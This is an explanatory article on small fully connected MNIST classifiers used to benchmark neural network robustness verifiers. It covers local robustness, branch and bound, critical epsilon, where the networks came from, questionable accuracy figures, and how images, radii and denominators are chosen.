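# Small MNIST networks as benchmarks for robustness verification, and how far their robustness figures can be trusted

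## What is being verified, and what counts as ground truth?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves over a whole region of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. Much of the work concerns a weakness that Christian Szegedy and his co-authors made widely known in 2013. A change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Attack programs are good at finding adversarial examples, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, noted that new classes of attack had often defeated defences that looked successful when published. A verifier is a program that tries to prove whether a given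 region contains an adversarial example.

Proving that a network is robust takes a lot of computation, and the amount can grow steeply with the network's size, so developers of verifiers have long tested them on small classifiers of handwritten digits. The digits come from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images in ten classes, 0 to 9. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). US Census Bureau employees and high school students wrote the original digits. The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test images but kept only 10,000. The other 50,000 were missing until *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them.

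An MNIST classifier takes 784 numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It returns ten scores, and the digit with the highest score is the label. In a fully connected network, every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units has about 199,000 weights and constants. That is small for a neural network, but still hard to analyze for a program that has to reason about all of them at once.

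### Local robustness

Take an image x₀ with correct label y, and a perturbation radius ε. The l∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, and the l∞ ball around x₀ is the set of valid images within distance ε:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i }

The network is locally robust on x₀ at radius ε if the correct digit has the highest score everywhere in the ball:

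s_y(x) > s_j(x) for every x in B(x₀, ε) and every digit j ≠ y

All 784 pixels may change at once, each in its own direction. At ε = 0.1, a pixel can move by up to about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white. Tjeng and colleagues include the condition 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, which keeps every pixel between black and white. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, state the property over all real-valued inputs, so a misclassified image with pixels darker than black would count against the network. The difference can matter for MNIST because much of each image is pure black.

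A verification question, or instance, consists of a network, an image and a radius. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, also includes a time limit in its definition. This year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), gives one MNIST classifier with 100 input images as a typical benchmark.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

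The ball contains too many images to test one by one. Even if each pixel could only keep its value or change by exactly ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ versions of one digit, a number with 237 digits. Verifiers instead use the gap between the correct digit's score and the highest score among the other nine. If the smallest gap anywhere in the ball is above zero, the network is robust there. The verifier does not have to find that smallest gap exactly, because any positive lower bound on it is enough, as *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains.

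The simplest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic, which *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) sets out unit by unit. Every pixel lies in a known interval. A first-layer unit's weighted sum is smallest when each pixel with a positive weight is at the bottom of its interval and each pixel with a negative weight is at the top, and largest when these are reversed. The resulting intervals are the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the scores.

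These bounds often fix what a ReLU unit does. If its sum stays below zero throughout the ball, the unit always outputs zero and can be removed from the problem; if the sum stays above zero, the unit passes it on unchanged, so it is linear. The difficulty comes from undecided units, whose sum can take either sign. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that on an average test image about 257 of the 400 units were always off, 87 were always on, and 55 were undecided.

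For an undecided unit, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where the sum is negative and one where it is positive. Each case has one fewer undecided unit and therefore tighter bounds. The verifier keeps splitting until every case has a positive gap or it finds an input that the network mislabels. This method is called branch and bound. Fifty-five undecided units allow 2⁵⁵ combinations, but good bounds rule out most of them in large groups, and the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues took under four seconds per image on this network. But the problem is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every case.

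Many tools look for a counterexample first, because a quick search may settle the instance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include a description of one such tool, NNV, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs, then runs a rough analysis, then finer ones, and finally an exact one where possible, until it has a proof or runs out of time. A run therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample or an unresolved instance.

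A sound verifier never labels a non-robust instance robust. A complete verifier resolves every instance if it has enough time and memory. Tjeng and colleagues remark that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. It leaves some instances unresolved, though allowing more time can reduce their number.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Let an image have just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and let the network choose between labels A and B. It has two ReLU units:

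h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The score for A is h₁ and the score for B is h₂ + 0.1. The reference image is (0.6, 0.2), with correct label A. For this image, h₁ = 0.4, and h₂ = 0 because the sum inside it is −0.2. A therefore scores 0.4 and B scores 0.1, a gap of 0.3.

At ε = 0.05, the first pixel ranges over [0.55, 0.65] and the second over [0.15, 0.25]. The sum inside h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the sum inside h₂ lies between −0.3 and −0.1. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so neither unit is undecided. The gap is at least 0.3 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.2, so interval arithmetic alone proves that the network is robust at this radius.

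At ε = 0.14 the pixels range over [0.46, 0.74] and [0.06, 0.34]. The sum inside h₁ is still positive, at least 0.12. The sum inside h₂ now runs from −0.48 to 0.08, so this unit is undecided. Interval arithmetic takes the worst value of each unit separately and gives a lower bound of 0.12 − 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.06 for the gap, which doesn't show whether the gap stays positive.

Splitting on the sign of the sum inside h₂ resolves this. If the sum is negative, then h₂ = 0 and the gap is at least 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02. If it is positive, the gap is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 = 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.22 because x₂ is at most 0.34. The gap is positive in both cases, so the network is also robust at 0.14. The interval bound failed because it combined a low h₁ with a high h₂, and no single image produces both.

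At ε = 0.16 the image (0.44, 0.36) is inside the ball. It gives h₁ = 0.08 and h₂ = 0, so A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.1. This is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once.

The exact limit is 0.15, where the two scores tie at the image (0.45, 0.35). Interval arithmetic without splitting proves robustness only below 0.125, so a verifier that used nothing else would leave radii from 0.125 up to 0.15 unresolved. The gap can be much larger on real MNIST networks. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues found that on small networks, the best radius guaranteed by the incomplete methods of the day was on average less than half the true one. Bounds have improved much since then. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, optimises its bounds during the run, but for smaller networks it still combines them with a mixed-integer formulation, the type of exact encoding Tjeng and colleagues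 used.

### From one image to many

No useful network is robust around every image, so the usual summary is robust accuracy at radius ε, the fraction of images on which the network is locally robust at ε. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines it this way for complete methods. The result depends heavily on the ε chosen beforehand.

The alternative is to find, for each image, the largest radius at which the network is still locally robust. This is the image's critical ε, written ε*, and in the two-pixel example it is 0.15. A verifier that only answers yes or no can find it by binary search, repeatedly halving the range between a radius with a proof and a radius with a counterexample. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this on a network with three layers of 24 units. For each of ten test images, they searched for the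 nearest image that the network would assign each of the nine wrong labels. With the l∞ distance, only 38 of the 90 searches finished. More recently, Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, obtained a value for every image they examined on twelve MNIST networks, most of them much larger. Strictly, these values are lower bounds, because the search used a grid of radii 0.002 apart. On that grid, the two-pixel example's critical ε of 0.15 would come out as 0.149.

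The two measures are tied together. Every image within distance 0.02 of x₀ is also within 0.05, so a network that is robust at 0.05 must be robust at 0.02. It follows that each image has a single threshold: the network is robust at every radius up to ε* and at none beyond it. Being robust at ε is then the same as having a critical ε of at least ε, and

robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with ε* ≥ ε) / (number of images)

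Suppose five images have critical values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.03 and 40% at ε = 0.04. (At the threshold itself there is a technicality. Kielhöfer and colleagues count only changes strictly smaller than ε, which makes the equation exact even when two scores tie at the boundary.)

Robust accuracy depends on whether it includes images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. These images have no critical ε, and Bosman and colleagues point out that authors differ on whether to count them as failures or leave them out. For their network with two layers of 200 units, trained to resist perturbations, Tjeng and colleagues reported an error of 4.02% on unaltered test images and 9.74% at ε = 0.1. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified 402 without perturbation, an attacker could make it misclassify another 572, and 9,026 were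 robust. Robust accuracy is therefore 90.3% if the 402 images count as failures and 94.0% if they are left out.

### Three things called ground truth

Writers on verification use "ground truth" to mean at least three different things, and this ambiguity alone can lead to mistakes in arguments about whether a benchmark has a ground truth.

One meaning of "ground truth" is the correct verdict on a single instance, that is, whether the network is locally robust on this image at this radius. Ladner and colleagues say that this verdict is generally not known in advance for competition instances. When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the lack of known verdicts by providing networks with deliberately planted counterexamples, so that some of the answers are known. Carlini and colleagues also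 use the term for a single image, defining a "ground-truth adversarial example" as the misclassified image provably closest to the original.

Another is the robust accuracy of one network over the full test set. This is also a fixed number, and a verifier can compute it if the network is easy enough. The 9.74% above is such a figure. Tjeng and colleagues settled all 10,000 images in about ten hours on eight processors. For another network, with a single hidden layer of 500 units, their verifier reached its 20-minute limit on many images, so in 2017 they could only show that between 14.36% and 30.81% of the test set was not robust.

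The last is the robust accuracy over all the handwritten digits that the same sort of people might have written and the same process might have turned into pixels. Kielhöfer and colleagues define robust accuracy this way, as a probability for an arbitrary image, and estimate it from the share in a test set. They add that the set of all such images is usually unknown. Nobody can compute this number, but it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use the network on new digits.

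The 50,000 recovered digits give an idea of how much a test set can differ from the wider population. Yadav and Bottou trained a convolutional network on MNIST and measured an error of 0.82% on the official test images and 1.08% on the recovered ones. The margins of error, 0.2 and 0.1 points, just overlap, so chance could explain the difference for this network. But several other types of classifier, including fully connected networks, also did slightly worse on the recovered digits. These error rates are for unaltered images, and robust accuracy need not change by the same amount.

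If a verifier that never errs or runs out of time finds a network robust on 91 of 100 images, then 91% is exact for those images but only an estimate for the test set and for digits in general. A different hundred images would probably have given a different number, and more computing time per image does not reduce this sampling error. A sample of 100 also yields only whole percentages, so it could not produce the 90.26% of the network above. Reference figures can be estimates too. Kielhöfer and colleagues judge their statistical methods against a "ground truth" estimated from 850 critical ε values per network, which is more accurate than an estimate from 100 would be.

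It also matters which 100 images are verified. Bosman and colleagues, following earlier work, used the first 100 images of the test set. According to Yadav and Bottou, high school students wrote the first 5,001 test images and Census Bureau employees wrote the remaining 4,999, and the employees' digits are so much cleaner that they add little to the total error. The first 100 images therefore contain only students' digits, so even reliable verification results on them don't cover the employees' handwriting.

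## Which MNIST networks are used, and where do they come from?

Researchers who test verifiers on MNIST download trained networks from the repositories of older tools. There is no official set, but some of these networks have become standard through repeated use. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of 79 image classifiers, 41 of them for MNIST. Thirty-three of the MNIST networks come from ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. The other eight come from the verifiers Marabou, Venus, VeriNet and MIPVerify and from the competition VNN-COMP.

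The twelve networks that Bosman and colleagues used to measure critical ε come from this collection. They are fully connected ReLU classifiers, trained without any attempt to make them resist perturbations. The study began with fifteen networks but dropped three that caused input or memory errors. Seven of the twelve come from ETH Zurich, and the other five very probably come from one research group at Imperial College London.

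### The Imperial College networks

König and colleagues complain that papers on new verifiers usually report results on only a few networks, often ones made just to test the new method. VNN-COMP began in 2020 partly to change this. In the call for participation, its organisers described a friendly competition without rankings, meant mainly to share and standardise benchmarks, which they expected to include MNIST classifiers. Eight teams took part. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) lists five benchmarks for 2020, three of them based on MNIST: one with fully connected ReLU networks, one with fully connected networks that use the smoother sigmoid and tanh functions, and one with convolutional networks.

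SAIL, the Imperial College group, entered two verifiers in VNN-COMP, Venus and VeriNet, and also supplied three fully connected MNIST networks. Its announcement doesn't name the networks, but they are almost certainly net_256x2, net_256x4 and net_256x6. These are the only MNIST networks that König and colleagues attribute to VNN-COMP, and all three are fully connected.

König and colleagues trace two of the networks to verification tools, net to Venus and nn to VeriNet. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, by Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, introduced Venus and tested it on MNIST classifiers among others, so net may well date from that work. The network nn is easy to confuse with net_256x2, which has the same number of units and parameters. They are different networks, however, and nn has a test accuracy of only 75.7%, compared with 99.5% for net_256x2.

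### The ERAN networks

The ETH Zurich SRI Lab, which develops ERAN, offers many trained networks for download. They include 3x50, 3x100, 4x1024, 6x100, 6x200, 9x100 and 9x200, which Bosman and colleagues call relu_3_50, relu_3_100 and so on.

The accuracies support this match, as the two sources differ by less than one percentage point for each network. The SRI Lab reports that 6x100 correctly classifies 96.0% of the first 1,000 test images, 9x100 94.7%, 6x200 97.2% and 9x200 95.0%. On the full test set, Bosman and colleagues measured 96.8%, 95.6%, 96.9% and 95.6%, respectively. Some of the networks are probably several years older than the studies that use them, since the SRI Lab used 6x100 to compare DeepZ and DeepPoly, two methods it published in 2018 and 2019.

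ERAN's list also contains networks that few other studies of fully connected ReLU classifiers use in full. The 6x500 network, for example, comes in nine versions, one for each combination of three activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh) and three kinds of training (ordinary, and two strengths of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples).

### Layers and parameters

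The names give a number of layers and a width, but they don't all count layers in the same way. A parameter count shows the difference. Between two fully connected layers there is one weight for every pair of units, plus one constant for each unit in the later layer. If relu_3_50 has two hidden layers of 50 units, its parameters are:

784 × 50 + 50 = 39,250 (pixels to first hidden layer)

50 × 50 + 50 = 2,550 (first to second hidden layer)

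50 × 10 + 10 = 510 (second hidden layer to the ten scores)

With two hidden layers of 50 units, relu_3_50 would have 42,310 parameters; with three, it would have 44,860. Bosman and colleagues give 42 thousand, so the 3 in the name includes the output layer. They give 269 thousand for net_256x2, which matches the 269,322 parameters calculated for two hidden layers, so the 2 in that name excludes the output layer. By the same conventions, relu_6_100 has five hidden layers and net_256x6 has six.

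The table gives the sizes of all twelve networks. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes and match the rounded counts of Bosman and colleagues, who also measured the accuracies. The names net and nn don't include layer sizes, so for these two networks the table gives the sizes that reproduce the published numbers of units, layers and parameters.

| Network | Source | Hidden layers × width | Hidden ReLU units | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
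|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | Venus | 2 × 512 | 1,024 | 669,706 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| nn | VeriNet | 2 × 256 | 512 | 269,322 | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| net_256x2 | VNN-COMP | 2 × 256 | 512 | 269,322 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| net_256x4 | VNN-COMP | 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 400,906 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| net_256x6 | VNN-COMP | 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 532,490 | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| relu_3_50 | ERAN | 2 × 50 | 100 | 42,310 | 96.4% | 96.2% |
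| relu_3_100 | ERAN | 2 × 100 | 200 | 89,610 | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| relu_4_1024 | ERAN | 3 × 1,024 | 3,072 | 2,913,290 | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| relu_6_100 | ERAN | 5 × 100 | 500 | 119,910 | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| relu_6_200 | ERAN | 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 319,810 | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| relu_9_100 | ERAN | 8 × 100 | 800 | 150,210 | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| relu_9_200 | ERAN | 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 440,410 | 95.7% | 95.6% |

The SRI Lab's unit counts are slightly higher than the table's for every ERAN network except 4x1024. The lab lists 110 units and three activation layers for 3x50, which fits two hidden layers of 50 and an output layer of ten. This suggests that these networks also apply ReLU to their ten scores. If so, no score can fall below zero, and the correct digit can outscore the others only if its score before the last ReLU is the highest and above zero. Anyone who rebuilds such a network without the last ReLU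 could get a different verdict on some images.

ERAN also gives different names to networks of the same size. Its 5x100 and 6x100 networks both have 510 units and six activation layers. The sources disagree about how 5x100 was trained. The SRI Lab lists it as trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks more robust, while König and colleagues list its training as standard. Bosman and colleagues did not include 5x100 among their twelve networks, but a study that treated it as a standard network could overestimate how robust standard networks are.

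### Accuracies that need explaining

Two of the networks, net and net_256x2, misclassify about 0.4% and 0.5% of the test images. This is surprising because Yadav and Bottou's convolutional network misclassifies 0.82%, and convolutional networks usually do better on images than plain fully connected ones.

Both networks also do as well on the test images as on the training images. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly normally does worse on new images. For example, net_256x6 has an error of 0.3% on the training images and 2.2% on the test images. The net_256x2 network comes from the same source and has layers of the same width, but its error is 0.5% on both. Equal accuracies are not suspicious in themselves. Each ERAN network's accuracy differs by at most half a percentage point between the two sets, but these networks misclassify between 3% and 6% of their training images,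 so they have not fitted the training data closely enough to produce a large gap.

Chance can't account for this. With 10,000 test images and an error of 0.5%, the standard error is

√(0.005 × 0.995 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0007

or 0.07 percentage points. A network with a true error of 2% would practically never score 99.5%.

Someone may have trained these networks on all 70,000 MNIST images, including the test set. net_256x4, with 99.1% and 99.0%, could be a milder case. Other possible explanations are less troubling. Training on shifted or distorted copies of the digits can raise test accuracy and narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and mixing up image files during the measurement could produce equal figures for any network. No published account of the training settles which explanation is correct.

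Testing net on the 50,000 recovered MNIST digits, which are very unlikely to have been in anyone's training data, could show whether it was trained on the official test images. If its true error rate is near 0.4%, it should misclassify a few hundred of the recovered digits at most. If it was trained on the test images and otherwise performs like net_256x6, it should misclassify about a thousand.

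Training on the test images would affect more than a network's accuracy figure. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between critical ε on training images and on test images for these twelve networks. They took this as a sign that robustness carries over to new inputs, but the comparison would provide no evidence of that for a network trained on both sets.

nn has the opposite problem. An accuracy of 75.7% is very poor for MNIST, and the network's size can't be the reason, since net_256x2 is equally large. Bosman and colleagues also trained the same architecture themselves with two kinds of adversarial training and reached 91.0% and 80.2% on the test set, even though such training usually costs accuracy. A mismatch in pixel scaling is one possible cause. Some training programs shift and stretch the pixel values first, and a network trained that way does badly on plain values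 from 0 to 1. ERAN has settings for exactly this kind of rescaling. It is only a guess in the case of nn, but a robustness figure for nn would mean little if the network had received its inputs on the wrong scale.

relu_4_1024 is another weak classifier for its size. It has by far the most parameters of the twelve and the lowest accuracy of the ERAN group. With FGSM, a form of adversarial training that uses a quick one-step attack, Bosman and colleagues raised its test accuracy from 94.1% to 97.8%. The downloaded version is therefore not a good example of what a network of this design can do.

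### Other MNIST networks in verifier papers

Many verifier papers use other MNIST classifiers, including those from Carlini and colleagues and from Tjeng and colleagues, who developed MIPVerify. König and colleagues included one MIPVerify network in their collection as rsl18a-linf01. It is probably the one with a single hidden layer of 500 units, and its training used semidefinite programming to bound the damage an attacker can do. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) also reported results on MNIST networks. The verifier it introduced starts from an approximate solution and looks for the ReLU units that most violate their exact constraints.

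Results on these networks are hard to compare with results on the twelve in the table. Ordinarily trained and robustly trained networks can differ greatly in how much perturbation they withstand and how long a verifier needs. Size also matters, because a verifier that reaches a verdict on every image for a network as small as that of Carlini and colleagues, with 72 hidden units, may still fail to do so for net_256x6, which has 1,536.

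### Why researchers keep using them

These networks are attractive mainly because complete verifiers can nearly always finish on them. Bosman and colleagues ran 2,301 searches for critical ε on the twelve networks, and only 61 had a time-out or error that widened the range in which the true value could lie. On a larger fully connected network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, 24 test images produced only time-outs and errors. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the newer verifier α,β-CROWN still left 14.33% of 10,000 test images unresolved on a wide convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Researchers who need an exact figure for every image, rather than a range, therefore have good reason to stay with small MNIST networks.

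The files are also easy to get. VNN-COMP put its 2020 benchmarks in a public repository, and the SRI Lab offers its networks together with a set of test images. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the standard file formats that the competition required from 2021, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property to prove. A developer no longer has to rebuild a network from its description in a paper, which removes one source of error.

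Reusing networks also makes it harder for researchers to favour their own method, even unintentionally, by training networks with a design that suits it. Bosman and colleagues give this as their reason for taking networks that other robustness studies had used. König and colleagues likewise chose only published networks, so that their collection would be representative of the networks on which researchers usually test verifiers. The collection can support conclusions about how verifiers perform on the problems researchers usually study, but its relevance to networks in practical use needs separate evidence.

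Reuse also has drawbacks. Every later study inherits the faults of the original files, so if net was trained on the test images, that affects every copy of it. Repeated use also gives developers time to adjust their tools to particular networks, and those who supply a benchmark may have a head start. In 2021 VeriNet was the best tool in the MNISTfc category, according to SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award*, and the same group had supplied the fully connected MNIST networks the year before. The result may still have been fair, since VeriNet may simply have suited this type of network, but the group's dual role is a reason to look at results on other networks as well.

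### Which are still in use?

The fully connected MNIST benchmark returned in 2022, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists it in its results as "Mnist Fc". König and colleagues count only two MNIST networks among that year's image-robustness benchmarks, so it is unclear whether all three original networks were used. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers still named MNIST among the existing benchmarks they expected to use.

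By 2026 the benchmark, now called MNIST_FC, had been used to build a harder one. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It does this by turning units that are always on or always off within the ball into undecided ones. Its developers argue that many established benchmarks no longer distinguish between modern verifiers because they have become either too easy or too hard.

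A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose a unit's sum z is positive throughout the ball, so that the unit passes z on unchanged. For any constant t,

z = t + max(0, z − t) − max(0, t − z)

If t lies inside the range of z, both ReLU units on the right are undecided. The output is unchanged, but the verifier has more cases to consider. The 2026 benchmark includes both the original and altered networks for selected MNIST_FC instances, so the older networks are still in the competition.

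The same competition also includes newer MNIST classifiers. The developers of the verifier CORA contributed a ReLU architecture that they describe as 7x250, with separate versions for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. They trained each version in three ways, two of which aim to make the network more robust and easier to verify, and they set short time limits to reward fast tools. Another benchmark joins an MNIST classifier to a network that generates slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier must check whether the classifier labels all of them correctly. Slanting a digit is a more realistic change than altering every pixel independently, but the results can't be converted into a critical ε for the twelve networks in the table.

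## How are the images, radii and time limits chosen?

A researcher has to decide which images to verify, how large a perturbation to allow and how long the verifier may work on each query. Verifying every image is rarely practical. Bosman and colleagues needed 8,132 hours of processor time to find critical ε for about 200 images on each of the twelve networks, or about three and a half hours per value. At that rate, verifying all 70,000 MNIST images on all twelve networks would take more than 300 years.

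### Picking the images

The simplest rule is to take images in the order the dataset stores them, which lets anyone reproduce the selection without a list of image numbers. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) reports results for the first 100 test images. Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 test images and the first 100 training images.

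Other researchers fix the number of images per digit. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 training images and 100 test images of each digit, 2,000 in all. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses one random test image per digit, or ten images per network.

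VNN-COMP draws its test images at random. In 2024 and 2025, participants had to fix their tools' settings before the final test sets became public (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*; Kaulen and colleagues). This makes it harder to tune a tool to particular images. But results from two draws may differ just because the images do.

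Published descriptions of the selection don't always agree. Bosman and colleagues say they took the first 100 images "following" the earlier work of König and colleagues, but König and colleagues write only that they sampled 100 images per network. An appendix to the Bosman study also calls its 100 training images random. The per-class study describes its images as a random selection within each digit, while Kielhöfer and colleagues say they chose their images in the same way but describe them as the first 100 of each digit. Anyone repeating these measurements would have to look up the image numbers in the published data. A random draw with a published seed avoids this problem, and Bosman and colleagues used one for their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images.

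The number of instances can also exceed the number of images. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses 100 instances from 70 images for an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, and 78 instances from 52 images for a network with four such layers. Instances that use the same image at different radii are not independent, so 100 instances from 70 images provide less information about a network than 100 different images would.

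| Source | Images | Radii | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | 100 per network | nine, from 0.004 to 0.04 | one hour per query |
| Bosman and colleagues, twelve networks | first 100 training, first 100 test | search from 0.001 to 0.4 | one hour per query |
| Bosman and colleagues, per-class study | 100 per digit from each set | search from 0.001 to 0.8 | one hour per query |
| Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2026 | random draw | set by the benchmark's proposer | set by the proposer, six hours in total |

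### What the first hundred test images contain

The first 100 labels in the MNIST test file are 8 zeros, 14 ones, 8 twos, 11 threes, 14 fours, 7 fives, 10 sixes, 15 sevens, 2 eights and 11 nines. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the full test set, so eights are badly underrepresented here. About one in 400 random samples of 100 images would contain two or fewer eights.

The effect on a network depends on how well it handles each digit. The relu_4_1024 network correctly classifies 99.7% of the ones in the full test set but only 82.9% of the eights, according to the per-class study. Its expected accuracy on a sample with the digit counts above is

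Σ (images of digit d / 100) × (accuracy on digit d) ≈ 95.0%

compared with 94.1% on the full test set. The shortage of eights and the other imbalances therefore add about one percentage point before anyone perturbs a pixel.

Handwriting may also bias the sample of the first 100 test images. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction places the census employees' neat digits in the second half of the test set, contrary to the common claim that the first 5,000 images are cleaner and easier. If so, the first 100 should be slightly harder than average. But ten of the twelve networks classify at least as many of them correctly as their published test accuracy predicts. This gives no sign that the first 100 are unusually hard, though the evidence is weak because the networks probably find many of the same images difficult. It also concerns only unperturbed images, and an image that is easy to classify can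 still have a small critical ε.

### Robustness differs between digits

Bosman and colleagues studied three of the twelve networks class by class to find out whether some digits are easier to attack than others. They chose relu_4_1024, which had the highest median critical ε on training images; net, which had the highest minimum on training images; and net_256x4, which had the highest minimum on test images. They searched for critical ε on each correctly classified image. Time-outs or memory errors affected about 2% of the instances.

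They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare digits. For each pair of digits, the test compares the fractions of images whose critical ε is below a given radius, and takes the largest difference over all radii. They conclude that robustness differs significantly between digits, though their detailed results show a significant difference at the 5% level for about four-fifths of the pairs, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty. On relu_4_1024, for example, twos and nines did not differ significantly.

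The per-class study found that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different one, so the mix of digits can change a ranking. In an invented example, network A is robust on 90% of ones and 50% of eights, and network B on 75% of ones and 70% of eights. On equal numbers of ones and eights, B leads by 72.5% to 70%. The first 100 test images contain 14 ones and 2 eights, and on those 16 images A leads by 85% to 74%.

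A balanced sample prevents this kind of accident. It also makes the results for single digits usable, which they hardly are with two eights.

The accuracies for single digits also show that the published test accuracy of net, 99.6%, is wrong. On the full test set, its accuracy ranges from 96.8% for fours and nines to 99.0% for zeros. Overall accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the best digit, and the average of the ten values is 97.8%. The published figure is probably a copy of the training accuracy, which is also 99.6%. This removes the main reason to suspect that net was trained on the test images. There is a similar discrepancy for net_256x4, which has a published test accuracy of 99.0% but averages 97.6% over the ten digits. The same mistake could explain why net_256x2 has equal accuracies on training and test images, but the study did not include that network.

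### Images that the network already gets wrong

For each network, Bosman and colleagues exclude the images it misclassifies without perturbation. Of the first 100 test images, this leaves 76 for nn and all 100 for net_256x2. The two networks are therefore scored on different sets of images, which favours nn because the 24 images it misclassified don't count against it.

That advantage can be estimated from Bosman and colleagues' results, where the mean critical ε is 0.027 for nn, over 76 images, and 0.034 for net_256x2, over 100. Counting nn's 24 misclassified images as zero lowers its mean to 0.76 × 0.027 ≈ 0.021 and nearly doubles the difference between the networks, from 0.007 to 0.013.

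The problem also affects comparisons between versions of one network. After FGSM training, 92 training images and 89 test images remain for nn. The table with these figures lists 81 of each for the ordinary nn, but another table in the same study lists 80 training and 76 test images. One of the tables is probably wrong, because the authors say they used the same images throughout.

The choice of denominator for robust accuracy can distort a comparison in the same way. The per-class study gives a robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 of 94.8% for net and 93.9% for relu_4_1024. It also says that misclassified images should count when robust accuracy is calculated. The 93.9% can't include them, because relu_4_1024 correctly classifies only 935 of the 1,000 test images and 929 of the 1,000 training images even without perturbation. If the percentages refer to the test images, of which net classifies 975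 correctly, the two conventions give:

net: 924 robust images; 924 / 975 = 94.8%, or 924 / 1,000 = 92.4%

relu_4_1024: 878 robust images; 878 / 935 = 93.9%, or 878 / 1,000 = 87.8%

The networks differ by only 0.9 percentage points when misclassified images are left out, but net leads by 4.6 points when those images count as failures.

Both conventions are reasonable. Leaving out misclassified images measures how well a network's correct answers withstand perturbation, while counting them measures how often the network is both right and robust. A user choosing between two classifiers usually needs the second figure. Another option is to compare two networks only on images that both classify correctly, as Bosman and colleagues did when calculating how closely critical ε values agree between networks. Both networks are then tested on the same images, but the comparison still ignores the difference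 in accuracy.

Some authors keep misclassified images in the denominator without drawing attention to it. *Accelerating Robustness Verification* lists 98 valid inputs out of 100 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and reports 98 out of 100 as robust at the smallest radius. The network was robust at that radius on every image it classified correctly, but a reader could think it failed on two perturbed images.

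### Why 0.012?

König and colleagues verified each network at nine radii but concentrated their analysis on ε = 0.012. Their stated reasons are that it lies in the middle of the values other authors had commonly chosen and that it is larger than 1/255 (about 0.004), which is one step between neighbouring grey levels and the smallest radius in the literature they reviewed. Bosman and colleagues later described 0.012 as widely used. The argument for this radius thus rests mainly on common use, and neither group links it to a disturbance that a camera or scanner would produce.

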